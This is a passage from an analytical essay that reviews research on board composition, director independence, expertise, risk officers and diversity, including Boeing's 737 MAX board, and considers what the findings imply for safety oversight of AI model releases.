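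Real board members do no better than students. Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021, *Quality of group decisions by board members*) recruited 141 managing and supervisory board members from Dutch non-profit organisations and put them into groups of three to choose a manager. One candidate had seven good points and three bad, and the other two each had four good points and six bad. All eight board members who saw the complete profiles in a trial run picked the best candidate. When the researchers split the information among the group members, only 8 of the 42 groups that reached a decision (19%) chose that candidate.

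Most groups (35) had a majority for one candidate before discussion, and 29 of them chose that candidate. A member who was initially the only supporter of the best candidate persuaded the group in just two cases. The groups were still fairly confident in their choices, and their confidence was not significantly related to whether they were right.

The task was harder than a real board meeting in one respect, because the researchers collected the information sheets before the discussion and participants had to rely on memory. Directors can usually keep their papers in front of them, though they have far more to read. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, list memory limits among the reasons groups fail at such tasks, along with a tendency to recall facts that favour one's first choice.

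Social ties may help members share what they know. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, gave groups of three a crime to solve. Strangers did best when everyone had the same clues. When important clues were known to only one member, groups with two or three acquaintances did better than groups of strangers. This gives some support to Adams and Ferreira's argument for friendlier boards, although the ties were among members, not between members and a chief executive. The finding isn't settled, since Coffeng and colleagues cite other research in which familiarity reduced information sharing.

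### Real dissenters and devil's advocates

In *Biased information search in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Frey and colleagues showed that the more members had chosen the same option before the discussion, the more strongly the group preferred information that supported it. A board could try to counter this bias by appointing someone who disagrees, which changes its makeup, or by asking an existing member to argue the other side, which changes only its procedure.

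A later experiment by Schulz-Hardt and others, published in 2006, tested the first approach by giving 135 groups of three a hidden profile. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups whose members disagreed found that candidate significantly more often, even when no member had preferred that candidate at first, and more often still when one had. Disagreement helped mainly by making the discussion more intense. The Dutch board members offer a small counterexample, since all seven groups in which each member had preferred a different candidate chose wrongly.

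Assigning people to disagree has worked less well. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues told each group member to argue for a particular option. These groups discussed more information than groups without instructions but didn't make better decisions. Coffeng and colleagues gave half of their groups either similar instructions or a form for listing pros and cons. Three of the 21 groups that had one of these procedures and reached a decision chose the best candidate, compared with five of the 21 groups without a procedure. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the groups with a procedure thought they had weighed the pros and cons better.

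In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), the psychologists Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared groups that included a person who really held a minority view with groups in which a devil's advocate argued the same position at the experimenters' request. The real dissenter led the other members to come up with more and better solutions. The devil's advocate was less effective even when the group knew that the advocate privately agreed with the assigned position. In a related experiment from the same year, Nemeth and other colleagues found that a devil's advocate could prompt people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

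These two experiments measured the ideas people came up with and didn't test whether a group changed its decision. They still suggest that a company gets less benefit from having a loyal director play the sceptic than from having a director who is actually sceptical. When the other directors know that the objections are an act, they have no reason to wonder whether they are wrong.

### Racially mixed juries

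Demographic diversity may also change how a group discusses a case. The psychologist Samuel Sommers tested this in *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making* (2006). Mock juries of six watched a video of the trial of a Black man accused of sexual assault. Some juries were all White, and others had four White and two Black members.

The mixed juries deliberated for about 51 minutes on average, compared with 38 for the all-White juries. They discussed about 30 facts of the case instead of 26 and made about four factual errors instead of seven. White jurors mentioned more facts and made fewer errors when they sat on mixed juries, so the Black jurors did not account for all of the improvement.

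Some of the effect appeared before deliberation began. At that point, about a third of the White members of mixed juries thought the defendant guilty, compared with about half of those on all-White juries. Knowing who else would be on the jury seems to have changed how they judged the evidence.

The experiment had no right answer, so we can't tell whether better discussion led to better verdicts. Race was also an obvious issue in this trial, which may have made White jurors more careful on racially mixed juries. A board reviewing a model's ability to write cyberattacks has less reason to react this way. The result may apply better to releases that could harm some groups more than others, such as face recognition, where members might check the evidence more carefully if they had to defend their reading of it to someone from an affected group.

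## Independent directors and corporate risk-taking

In the laboratory, outsiders stopped bad projects because the researchers gave them a reason to object and enough votes to win. Real directors may have neither, so economists have studied the records of thousands of companies to see what changes when more of a board is formally independent. Most of them measure profits, share prices or the chief executive's pay, because companies have to report those.

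*The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (Bhagat and Black, 1998) was the first large, long-term test of whether companies with more independent boards perform better. It scored big American companies by the share of independent directors on the board minus the share of insiders. Companies with higher scores did no better than the rest. Companies with low profits tended to make their boards more independent, but there was no evidence that this helped.

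Struggling companies add outside directors, and this selection problem makes the main result hard to interpret. Suppose independent directors add one percentage point to a company's profit margin, but companies appoint them only after falling one point behind their rivals. Companies with and without independent directors would then have the same margins, and independence would look useless. Fracassi and Tate note in *External Networking* that earlier researchers tried to allow for this and still found no benefit. Another possible explanation they offer is that some directors who count as independent have connections to the chief executive and don't act as unbiased monitors.

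### A rule that forced companies to add outsiders

Tung (2011) points out in *The Puzzle of Independent Directors* that eleven of the fourteen directors of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001, were formally independent. American lawmakers nonetheless responded to the scandals of those years by demanding more independence. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 allowed only independent directors on listed companies' audit committees, which oversee the accounts. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq also began to require an independent majority on the whole board.

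Many companies already met these rules, and the others had to change their boards. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) used this as a natural experiment in *When are outside directors effective?* They first estimated how much failing to meet the rules in 2000 increased a company's share of independent directors by 2005. They then tested whether that predicted increase, rather than the actual one, was related to changes in performance. This leaves out directors whom companies appointed for their own reasons. The method gives the right answer only if failing to meet the rules in 2000 had no other effect on later performance.

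On average, adding independent directors made no clear difference. The three economists suspected that the average hid two opposite effects, because outsiders can monitor a company only if they can find out what is going on inside it. They estimated how costly this was from the work of stock analysts, who are also outsiders trying to understand the company. Learning about a company is probably cheap if many analysts follow it, their earnings forecasts agree, and the forecasts turn out to be accurate. Duchin and his co-authors combined these three measures into one index. Tung gives the published results for a 10% increase in the share of independent directors:

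| Cost of learning about the company | Return on assets | Market value relative to assets (Tobin's Q) | Annual stock return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter of companies | 1.3% higher | 8.1% higher | 3.8% higher |
| Highest quarter of companies | 1.7% lower | 15.8% lower | 2.4% lower |

In an earlier draft, Duchin and colleagues (2007) explained the pattern with a simple model. As in Harris and Raviv's model, outsiders are less biased than insiders but know less, so a company is worth more with outsiders in control only if they can learn about it easily enough. The chief executive chooses the board and also likes having insiders in charge.

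Suppose chief executives would give up 3% of their company's value to keep a board of insiders. At a company that is easy to understand, outside directors would add 2%. That isn't enough for the chief executive to appoint them by choice, so a rule requiring them makes the company 2% more valuable. At a company that is hard to understand, the outside directors required by the same rule would lower the value by 2%. The rule's average effect across the two companies is zero.

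Companies seemed to consider how hard their business was to learn when they chose directors, but only slightly. Tung reports one estimate that the share of independent directors was 2.7% lower in the quarter of companies that were hardest to understand than in the quarter that were easiest.

Other researchers dispute whether this natural experiment works. In *The Trouble with Instruments*, Atanasov and Black (2021) re-examined the data using companies that were similar apart from whether they had to change. Among these companies, failing to meet the rules in 2000 no longer reliably predicted a larger increase in independent directors, which the method requires. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas had replied to an earlier version of the paper in 2015. The information-cost result fits the formal models well, but it is weaker evidence than its neat figures make it seem.

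### The cost of learning about an AI model

Analysts' earnings forecasts are a poor measure of how hard a release decision is to oversee. A director of an AI company needs to know what a model can do, whether its safeguards will hold and how much the tests could have missed. A director who has spent a career in banking or retail would probably find these things very hard to learn, even if analysts can forecast the company's revenue accurately.

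If the information-cost result carries over, adding independent directors with general business experience to such a company's board might not improve its decisions, and could make them worse. Directors who don't understand safety warnings, or can't tell which ones matter, could approve a dangerous model or delay a safe one.

How hard it is for directors to learn about a company isn't fixed, however. Tung notes that directors have much better access to a company than analysts do, so a board may understand its company well enough even when analysts are confused. Armstrong and colleagues concluded in *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?* that companies can change their transparency to suit the needs of a particular board. A safety board could make its own learning easier by paying outside testers, or by questioning safety staff without their managers in the room.

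Duchin and his co-authors found that directors' expertise had no significant effect on performance. But they categorized directors as financial experts, academics, and executives or consultants from other companies, so they didn't test whether outsiders who understand a company's technology do better than other outsiders.

### Independent on paper

Some companies met the new rules without replacing anyone. As CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017) explains, the legal definition of independence let them reclassify existing directors as independent. The number of independent directors went up, but the same people were making the decisions.

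New directors can also be less independent than they look, because the chief executive usually has some say in choosing them. In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) call directors "co-opted" if they joined the board after the chief executive took office. Suppose a board of ten has seven formally independent directors, four of whom joined after the current chief executive took office. The board is 70% independent by the usual measure, but only 30% of its members are both independent and not co-opted.

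The three economists examined about 1,500 large, medium and small listed American companies from 1996 to 2010. On average, 69% of directors were independent and 47% were co-opted, and the two shares were almost uncorrelated across boards. Poor stock returns normally make a chief executive more likely to lose the job, but this link was almost two-thirds weaker when the co-opted share was about 79% instead of 47%. Companies with more co-opted boards also paid their chief executives more, without tying the pay more closely to results, and spent more on buildings and equipment.

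The conventional measure of independence explained little of this. Independent directors who joined before the chief executive seemed to monitor more closely, but those who joined afterward seemed to monitor no better than other co-opted directors. This may help explain why Bhagat and Black found no relationship when they counted all independent directors together.

Coles and his co-authors had to guess which chief executives had been fired, because companies often describe a dismissal as a resignation. They counted every departure before the age of 60 as a firing. Their results mostly held up when they compared each company with itself over time, to rule out lasting differences between companies, and when they used the 2002 rule changes as a further check. Companies that had to find more independent directors under those rules hired them under a sitting chief executive, so their boards became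 more independent on paper and more co-opted at the same time.

This measure needs adjusting for AI companies. Where a founder is still in charge, nearly every director joined after the founder took over and so counts as co-opted. A director elected to Anthropic's board by the Long-Term Benefit Trust would also count, even though the trustees chose that director. The date of appointment matters only as a proxy for who chose the director, and at an AI company it may be better to find that out directly.

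A director may also feel close to a chief executive who played no part in appointing them. Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, looked for shared backgrounds between the chief executives and formally independent directors of America's 100 largest companies. They counted five kinds of tie: attending the same university at about the same time, serving in the military, coming from the same region, studying the same subject, and working in the same industry. They classed a director with two or more ties to the chief executive, including some ties through a third director, as "socially dependent". By the conventional definition, 87% of boards had an independent majority, but only 62% did after Hwang and Kim excluded socially dependent directors.

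Hwang and Kim found that formal independence alone had no significant effect on the chief executive's pay. When most directors were socially independent as well, pay was $3.3 million lower, against an average of $12.8 million. Chief executives with socially dependent boards were also less likely to leave. The extra pay under these boards went with worse performance later. This suggests weak oversight, and is evidence against the alternative explanation that friendly boards suit companies that need advice more than monitoring, and that such companies have good reason to pay more.

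Tung cautions that they did not account for other sources of influence, such as whether the chief executive was already in office when the directors joined. Any list of ties will also include some that don't matter and miss others that do. He describes a 2003 case in which two Stanford professors had to decide whether the software company Oracle should pursue a lawsuit against its own directors. One director was another Stanford professor, who had taught one of the pair, and two other directors had given the university millions of dollars. The judge doubted that the two professors could be impartial, although some rulebooks could have classed them as independent.

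Technical expertise and social independence can conflict. A machine-learning researcher from the AI industry would share both an industry and a field of training with a chief executive who studied machine learning. Hwang and Kim count each of these as a social tie, and two ties make a director socially dependent by their test. The people who can most easily understand a safety report are often former colleagues, students or friends of the people who wrote it. Recruiting from universities or government may weaken these ties, but it won't remove them all.

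Chief executives may also respond to an independent board by seeking allies among their senior executives. Kim and Lu (2016), in *Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated?*, found that when regulation made boards more independent, chief executives became more closely connected to their senior executives, partly by appointing people they already knew. This didn't happen where the chief executive gained social ties to independent directors instead. At an AI company, closer ties could make the executives who decide what the board hears about a model more loyal to the chief executive, offsetting some of the benefit of an independent board.

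### The deciding seat in a start-up

Listed companies have to appoint independent directors, but young private companies generally don't. *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle* (Ewens and Malenko, 2025) uses records from 2002 to 2017 on 7,780 American start-ups backed by venture capital. Their boards included independent directors, people tied to neither the founders nor the investors, about half the time.

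These startup boards have 4.5 members on average. At the first round of funding, founders and other executives most often hold a majority. After the second, a typical board has two executives, two investors and one independent director, who decides the outcome whenever the executives and investors disagree. By the fourth round, investors control 62% of boards.

Ewens and Malenko argue that the independent director's role is to mediate. If either side had a majority, it could sell the company or replace the chief executive on its own terms, and the other side would be less willing to invest money or effort in the first place. A neutral tie-breaker reassures both sides that this won't happen. A company that only wanted advice could get it without giving the adviser a vote.

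The appointments support this. An independent director was 19% more likely to hold the deciding vote after the first round if one of the investors had a record of replacing chief executives. That was less likely if the investors had already backed the same founder or chief executive in an earlier company, presumably because they expected fewer disputes. Ewens and Malenko observed who held the seats but not how anyone voted, so their data show where an independent director could decide a vote, but not how often one did.

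In the earlier example of a five-member board with a bloc of four, a lone sceptic never decided anything under the three-objection rule. A start-up's fifth director has much more influence because the other four are split between founders and investors. But these two groups disagree mainly about money and control. If both want to launch a model quickly, there is no tie to break, and they can outvote the independent director four to one. A tie-breaking seat protects outsiders only if at least some of the other directors take the outsiders' side.

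Founders have also gained power on start-up boards. Investors controlled 60% of boards after the second funding round among start-ups that first raised money in 2003, but about 25% among those that started in 2013. Ewens and Malenko attribute this partly to a greater supply of capital, which lets founders bargain for better terms. Frontier AI companies need unusually large sums, which should strengthen investors' bargaining position, but investors competing to fund these companies may accept little control.

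### Safer for whom?

If independent directors make a company more cautious, its profits may fall. A study that measures only profits would then make good safety oversight look like a failure. Something similar seems to have happened during the financial crisis of 2007–2008.

Erkens, Hung and Matos (2012), in *Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis*, studied 296 large financial companies in 30 countries. Those with more independent boards had worse stock returns from January 2007 to September 2008. The researchers found no sign in these companies' earlier volatility or expected risk of default that their directors had encouraged managers to take more risk before the crisis, which was one possible explanation for the worse returns.

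Instead, companies with more independent boards raised more money during the crisis by selling new shares. Suppose the total value of a bank's shares has fallen to $4 billion, and it raises another $4 billion by issuing more. The money makes the bank safer, but part of the benefit goes to its lenders, who are now more likely to be repaid. If that part is worth $1 billion, the existing shareholders lose roughly that amount, because new investors will pay only what their shares are worth. When Erkens and his co-authors excluded companies that had sold new shares, the link between independent boards and poor returns was no longer significant.

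Companies that raised more capital were also less likely to disappear from the stock market during the crisis than similar companies, though they did not perform better in the long run. Other differences between the companies could still explain these findings, but they held after the researchers accounted for directors' financial expertise and whether the board had a risk committee. On this reading, independent directors accepted a loss for shareholders to lower the chance of collapse. A safety board that delays a profitable model makes a similar trade-off, but the people it protects may have no dealings with the company.

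Researchers who measure risk directly disagree about whether independent directors raise or lower it. Jiraporn and Lee (2018), in *How do Independent Directors Influence Corporate Risk‐Taking?*, used the Sarbanes-Oxley rules as a natural experiment and found that greater board independence reduced the total volatility of stock returns by about 25%. Bradley and Chen (2014), in *Does Board Independence Reduce the Cost of Debt?*, used the same law and listing rules and found that independent directors set policies that made companies riskier, at the expense of lenders when credit was tight. These conflicting results give no firm basis for predicting that independent directors will make an AI company more cautious.

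Volatility is also a poor measure of danger to the public. A failed product that hurt nobody could halve a developer's share price, while a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping someone carry out a deadly attack might not affect the price until the attack happened.

Two studies are more relevant to the interests of people outside the company, and their results point in different directions. Chintrakarn, Jiraporn and colleagues (2020), in *How do independent directors view corporate social responsibility (CSR)?*, found that companies forced to add independent directors cut their social responsibility activities compared with companies that already had enough. These activities can include charity as well as protection from harm, so the cuts may not have made anyone less safe. But they suggest that independent directors of ordinary companies put shareholders first, though directors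 with a legal duty to a public mission may behave differently.

Zaman, Atawnah and colleagues (2021), in *Fiduciary duty or loyalty?*, studied penalties that American public companies paid for misconduct between 2001 and 2015. When the share of co-opted directors was one standard deviation higher, misconduct was 4.3% higher, equivalent to about $323,000 more in fines. The link was strongest for environmental and workplace violations, which hurt people other than shareholders. Co-opted directors also attended fewer meetings and proposed fewer agenda items.

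To address the selection problem, Zaman and his co-authors examined companies whose chief executive had died suddenly. After such a death, every existing director predates the new chief executive, for reasons unrelated to the company's conduct. The results again linked co-opted boards to more misconduct, although a new chief executive may change a company in many other ways. The fines also cover only violations that regulators detected and punished. A reckless AI release might break no law, or it might cause harm long before anyone traced that harm to the company.

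## Expert directors, risk officers and safety committees

An independent director may want to prevent harm without understanding how it could happen. The obvious remedy is to add directors who do understand, and the financial crisis of 2007–2008 let economists test it. Banks had bought complicated securities backed by American mortgages, and the losses appeared within two years. Some of the banks' directors knew far more about these securities than others.

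### Boards that didn't understand what their banks had bought

Hau and Thum (2009), in *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, studied the supervisory boards of the 29 largest German banks. A German supervisory board appoints and oversees the executives but doesn't run the bank. The two economists looked up the careers of 593 board members and scored each member on 14 yes-or-no questions. Three were about education, five about management, and six about finance, such as whether the member had ever worked in a bank or had recent experience of American financial markets.

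Hau and Thum could calculate crisis losses for 25 of the banks. Banks whose boards had more financial experience lost less relative to their assets. Hau and Thum put the reduction at 46% for a board one standard deviation above the average, but they measured losses on a logarithmic scale, and an exact conversion gives about 37%. Education and management experience had no significant effect. The sample was too small to show which kind of financial experience mattered most.

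Much of the difference was between private and state-owned banks. Politicians and officials held many board seats at state-owned banks, where 10% of the owners' representatives had financial market experience, compared with 37% at private banks. After adjusting for size, the state-owned banks lost about three times as much.

The selection problem applies here too, because a reckless chief executive may prefer directors who ask few questions. Hau and Thum tried to address it by predicting each board's competence from state ownership and the share of political appointees, which a chief executive can't control. The link between competence and losses remained. But state ownership could also have raised losses in other ways. State-owned banks earned less per employee before the crisis, and some observers thought they had no viable business. These banks might have gambled on risky securities whoever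 sat on their boards.

Hau and Thum answer that weak boards may also have caused the weak profits, by choosing poor executives. Choosing executives is thus a second way for directors' expertise to affect results. A safety board that never reads a test report could still affect every launch if its members can tell a careful chief executive from a careless one and have the power to appoint the chief executive.

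### Experts who accepted more risk

By contrast, Minton, Taillard and Williamson found in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014) that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2008 financial crisis and did worse during it.

An earlier version of the paper, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (2010), covers between 193 and 322 American financial institutions a year from 2003 to 2008. Most were commercial banks, and all had more than $1 billion in assets. On average, about a quarter of the independent directors were financial experts, and more than a fifth of the institutions had none. Share prices fell by 40% on average in 2007 and 2008, and by roughly another 5% where the proportion of experts was one standard deviation higher.

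Once the researchers accounted for how much each bank had lent against property and how it was funded, this result disappeared for the sample as a whole but remained for the larger banks. Larger banks with more experts had also entered the crisis with less capital to absorb losses. These banks had not lent more against property, so if the experts did influence them, it may have been mainly in how they financed themselves.

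Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2011) offered two explanations. Experts may understand better than other directors that shareholders gain from risk, or they may be more comfortable with complex products because they know them well.

The first explanation can reconcile the German and American results. Suppose a bank with $5 billion of shareholders' money is offered a trade that has a 90% chance of earning $1 billion and a 10% chance of losing $15 billion. On average the trade loses $600 million. But shareholders can lose only their $5 billion, and lenders or taxpayers bear the rest, so shareholders gain $400 million on average. A director who understands the trade and serves the shareholders should approve it.

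Now suppose the bank is offered a trade with a 90% chance of earning $200 million and a 10% chance of losing $5 billion. On average, the trade would lose shareholders $320 million. An expert would turn it down, while a director who saw only that such trades usually paid off might approve it. Adding experts therefore leads to fewer blunders and more deliberate gambles. If the German state-owned banks were mostly blundering and the large American banks were mostly gambling, expertise would have reduced losses in Germany and increased them in the United States.

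On this account, how an expert responds to a warning depends on whose losses count. An AI company's owners also can't lose more than the company is worth, but a model that helped someone start an epidemic could do far more damage than that. A director paid in shares could fully understand the danger and still have a financial reason to vote for the launch.

Removing the financial stake might not be enough, though, if familiarity makes people less cautious. Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015), in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, studied 200 regional cooperative banks in Germany from 2004 to 2009. Banks with more financial expertise on their boards took more risk and performed no better. Customers usually own such banks and have equal votes regardless of how many shares they hold, so shareholder pressure is a less plausible explanation.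 Froneberg and his co-authors suspected that the entrepreneurs on these boards were overconfident. Someone who has spent years releasing AI models without a disaster might be overconfident in the same way.

The studies also define "expert" differently. Minton and colleagues included accountants, finance managers from other industries and business professors, and only 12% of their experts were commercial bankers. They noted that Fernandes and Fich, who instead measured directors' years of banking experience, got very different results for American banks. Martins, Mateus and colleagues found that, among 72 listed European banks, those that performed better in the crisis had more banking experts on their boards.

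Hau, Radach and Thum (2024), in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, surveyed the later research and concluded that most of it supports the original German finding. Their table of results is less convincing than it looks because it leaves out both Minton's study and Froneberg's, and many of the results concern profits rather than risk. They acknowledge that a correlation between competence and performance isn't direct evidence of cause, though they find a causal link very plausible.

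Hau and colleagues are more persuasive on how little a rule can do to make boards competent. Since 2009, German law has required a bank's supervisory board as a whole to have the knowledge and experience to do its job. When they scored 17 banks again in 2023, most boards had improved only slightly since 2008, and the regulator had rejected very few candidates. They also quote a journalist's account of Credit Suisse, the Swiss bank that ran into a liquidity crisis in 2023. Its appointments in 2015 included two eminent experts from outside banking, the head of a drug company and a pioneer of self-driving cars.

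### Who the risk officer reports to

Even an expert director works part-time and depends on employees to find problems. At banks, finding them is the job of the chief risk officer, who tracks risks across the whole company. An AI company's head of safety has a similar role.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, measured how much power risk officers had at 72 large American banks, using an index of six items. Four were about the officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was a senior executive, whether they were among the bank's five best-paid people, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were about the board's risk committee: whether it included an independent director with experience in finance, and whether it met more often than other banks' committees.

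The researchers measured a bank's risk by its average share-price fall on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which was 4.7% across the sample. Banks with stronger controls before the crisis had smaller falls during it, by about 11% for each standard deviation on the index. From 1995 to 2010, each standard deviation reduced the falls by 5% to 13%, depending on the method, which would bring a typical fall of 4.7% down to between 4.1% and 4.4%.

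Banks with more directors from the financial industry tended to have weaker controls. Ellul and Yerramilli take this to suggest that banks treat expert directors and strong controls as substitutes. If so, some expert boards may have done badly partly because their banks relied on a few knowledgeable directors instead of giving risk staff enough power.

A cautious bank might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous trades, without the officer changing anything. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, but a change in a bank's attitude to risk could still have affected both the officer's power and the bank's trades. Culture also seems slow to change. In their data, banks that suffered the worst falls during the Russian financial crisis of 1998 did not strengthen their controls afterwards any more than other banks did.

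Whom a risk officer reports to may matter as much as the officer's rank. In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (2012), Aebi, Sabato and Schmid studied 372 American banks. During the crisis, banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and profitability than other banks, and those whose officer reported to the chief executive did worse. Most of the other measures of risk oversight they tested, including a separate risk committee and a seat for the risk officer on the executive board, made no significant difference.

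This fits Adams and Ferreira's model, in which a chief executive who fears losing control withholds information from the board. A risk officer who reports directly to the board can pass that information on. Direct reporting also protects an officer whose warnings would cost the chief executive money, at least if the board decides on the officer's pay and dismissal. But the banks chose their own reporting lines, so the selection problem remains.

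The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, allowed a better test of whether committees and risk officers reduce risk. It required listed American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a separate risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. The committee needed an independent chair and at least one expert in managing risk, and had to meet at least quarterly.

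Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that already met the rules, using data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. Risk fell after the law passed, but it did not fall more at the banks that had to create a risk committee, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have made the committees look more effective than they were. The study found weak evidence that new risk officers were associated with more risk. It also compared banks just above and just below $10 billion and again found no effect from the committees. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2023) reported that too few banks were close to $50 billion to make the same comparison for risk officers.

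This is the strongest evidence on committees, but it is weaker evidence on expertise. The researchers couldn't tell from published biographies whether committee members understood risk, so they counted committees as compliant without checking this. The Act also required a risk officer to report to both the committee and the chief executive, which is not the arrangement that Aebi and colleagues found at the more successful banks. A bank could comply by appointing a risk officer with little power.

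New oversight can encourage risk-taking. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, cited by Balasubramanyan and colleagues, found that banks used more derivatives after hiring a chief risk officer. They attributed this to "moral licensing", in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to take chances afterwards. Managers at an AI company might likewise push harder for a launch because they assume the safety committee will catch anything serious.

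### Doctors, factory committees and computer security

Hospitals are a closer comparison for AI safety boards than banks are, because hospitals' mistakes injure people who have no stake in the organisation, while shareholders and lenders bear most of a bank's losses, at least at first. Veronesi, Kirkpatrick and Vallascas reported in 2013 that English public hospitals with a higher proportion of clinicians on their boards got better quality ratings. The link was clearest for doctors and much weaker for nurses and other health professionals. The researchers also tested whether successful hospitals attracted more doctors to their boards, and concluded that this didn't explain the result.

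A doctor on a hospital board has usually treated patients like the ones at risk, and in England is often a full-time executive of the hospital. A doctor who is also an executive has the relevant expertise and sees each day what is going wrong. The closest counterpart at an AI company would be a head of safety who sits on the board, rather than an outside AI researcher.

The effect of workplace safety committees, on which employees and managers look for hazards together, can depend heavily on training their members. Since 1994, Pennsylvania has given companies a discount on their accident insurance if they set up a certified committee. In 2010, Hangsheng Liu and colleagues found that injuries fell at companies that trained their committee members as the rules required, but so many companies ignored the rules that injuries fell no faster in the programme overall than at other companies. The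 companies that trained their members may have been more serious about safety in other ways. Still, the pattern suggests why the committees that Dodd-Frank required might have achieved little on average even if well-run ones worked.

Expertise can also make a company's record look worse by uncovering more problems. Higgs and colleagues (2016) found that companies with a board-level technology committee were more likely to report a security breach in a given year. The link came mainly from recently formed committees and weakened as they became established. Companies may set up committees because they expect attacks, or new committees may find and disclose breaches that would otherwise go unnoticed. An AI company that appoints security experts to its board might therefore report more incidents the following year without having become less safe.

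These studies compared organizations' overall records, which depend on thousands of decisions that never reach a board. None of them observed a board deciding whether to release a dangerous product.

### Boeing's board and the 737 MAX

The aircraft maker Boeing is a case study of one board and one product. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS received a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

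Shareholders sued the directors in Delaware, where Boeing is incorporated. Delaware law sets a high bar for such claims. Directors are liable if they made no good-faith effort to set up a system that would tell them about the company's most important risks, or if they had one and knowingly ignored its warnings. In September 2021 the judge, Morgan Zurn, let the case go ahead on both grounds. She ruled before any trial and had to assume that the shareholders' allegations were true, but the shareholders had based many of them on the board's own minutes and papers.

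No committee of Boeing's board was directly responsible for the safety of its aircraft. The audit committee handled risk but concentrated on financial matters. The full board did not discuss safety regularly, and no rule required managers to report on it. They reported only occasionally, and mostly favourably. Managers had seen warning signs that never reached the directors, and employees worried about safety had no established way to tell the board.

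Several directors nevertheless knew a good deal about aircraft or dangerous machinery. Dennis Muilenburg, the chairman and chief executive, was an aerospace engineer. David Calhoun had run General Electric's aircraft-engine business, Lawrence Kellner had run Continental Airlines, and Edmund Giambastiani was a retired admiral who had served on nuclear submarines. Many of the others came from politics, finance or unrelated industries.

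Missing information therefore explains the failure before the first crash better than missing expertise. Congressional investigators later found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and had judged the result catastrophic. An engineer on the board would have understood at once why that test mattered, but only after hearing about it. A more inquisitive expert might have asked for such results, but the directors who knew the industry had not insisted on regular safety reports, so adding another like them might not have changed much.

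Zico Kolter's expertise on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is likewise worth most if alarming test results reach him without his having to ask.

Lack of information is a weaker excuse for the board after the first crash. Within about two weeks, newspapers were reporting that Boeing hadn't told pilots about MCAS. The board first met to discuss the crash more than three weeks after it happened, on an optional call. In February 2019 it decided to delay its own investigation while regulators carried out theirs. The judge treated the crash as a warning that the directors could be liable for ignoring. By then they could have asked whether the aircraft should keep flying, and they didn't need to be engineers to think of that question. Directors with no ties to management and more technical confidence might have been quicker to doubt Muilenburg's assurances that the aircraft was safe, but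 this is a guess.

In 2019, Boeing's board set up a permanent aerospace safety committee, chaired by Giambastiani, and the company had its engineers report to the chief engineer instead of to the heads of business units. To settle the lawsuit, the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million, and Boeing agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety.

In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it in place. American investigators blamed Boeing for failing to give its factory staff adequate training, guidance and oversight. The accident shows that a safety committee with relevant expertise could still miss, or fail to correct, a serious weakness in the factory. It doesn't show how many other accidents the committee prevented, or whether different members would have prevented this one.

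## Diverse boards, risk and product recalls

Boeing agreed to add a director with one particular kind of experience. A company can also choose directors for how much they differ from one another, whether in demographics or in training and experience. Most of the research is about women directors.

Diversity could change decisions because new members have worked in other places and dealt with other people, so they bring different information. It could also weaken the pressure to conform, because people from different backgrounds are less likely to assume they agree. In Sommers's mock trials, White jurors discussed more facts when Black jurors sat with them, which fits the conformity explanation better than the information one.

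How many members who differ from the rest a board needs depends on which of these explanations is right. One member who knows the right things may be enough if information is what matters, but a lone newcomer may stay quiet if conformity is the problem. Suppose a director with doubts about a launch voices them 20% of the time when no colleague seems likely to agree, and 60% of the time when one does. Appointing one such director gives the board a 20% chance of hearing the doubts, and appointing a second raises it to 84%.

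### Recalls of dangerous medical products

Recalling a product is a safety decision similar to withdrawing an AI model after launch. *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* (Wowak, Ball and colleagues, 2021) covers 4,271 recalls of drugs, medical devices and similar products by 92 listed American companies from 2002 to 2013.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts recalls by severity. A class I recall involves a product that has a reasonable probability of causing serious injury or death. A class III recall involves a defect that is unlikely to harm anyone, such as a misprinted label. Companies can often ignore class III defects without consequences, so the researchers counted how many of these recalls each company started. For class I recalls, they measured how many days the company took to start the recall after learning of the defect.

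Women held 14% of board seats on average. According to Harvard Kennedy School's summary of the study, the researchers compared each company with itself as the share of women on its board changed. They also adjusted for factors including sales, the number of products, past recalls, and the board's independence and tenure.

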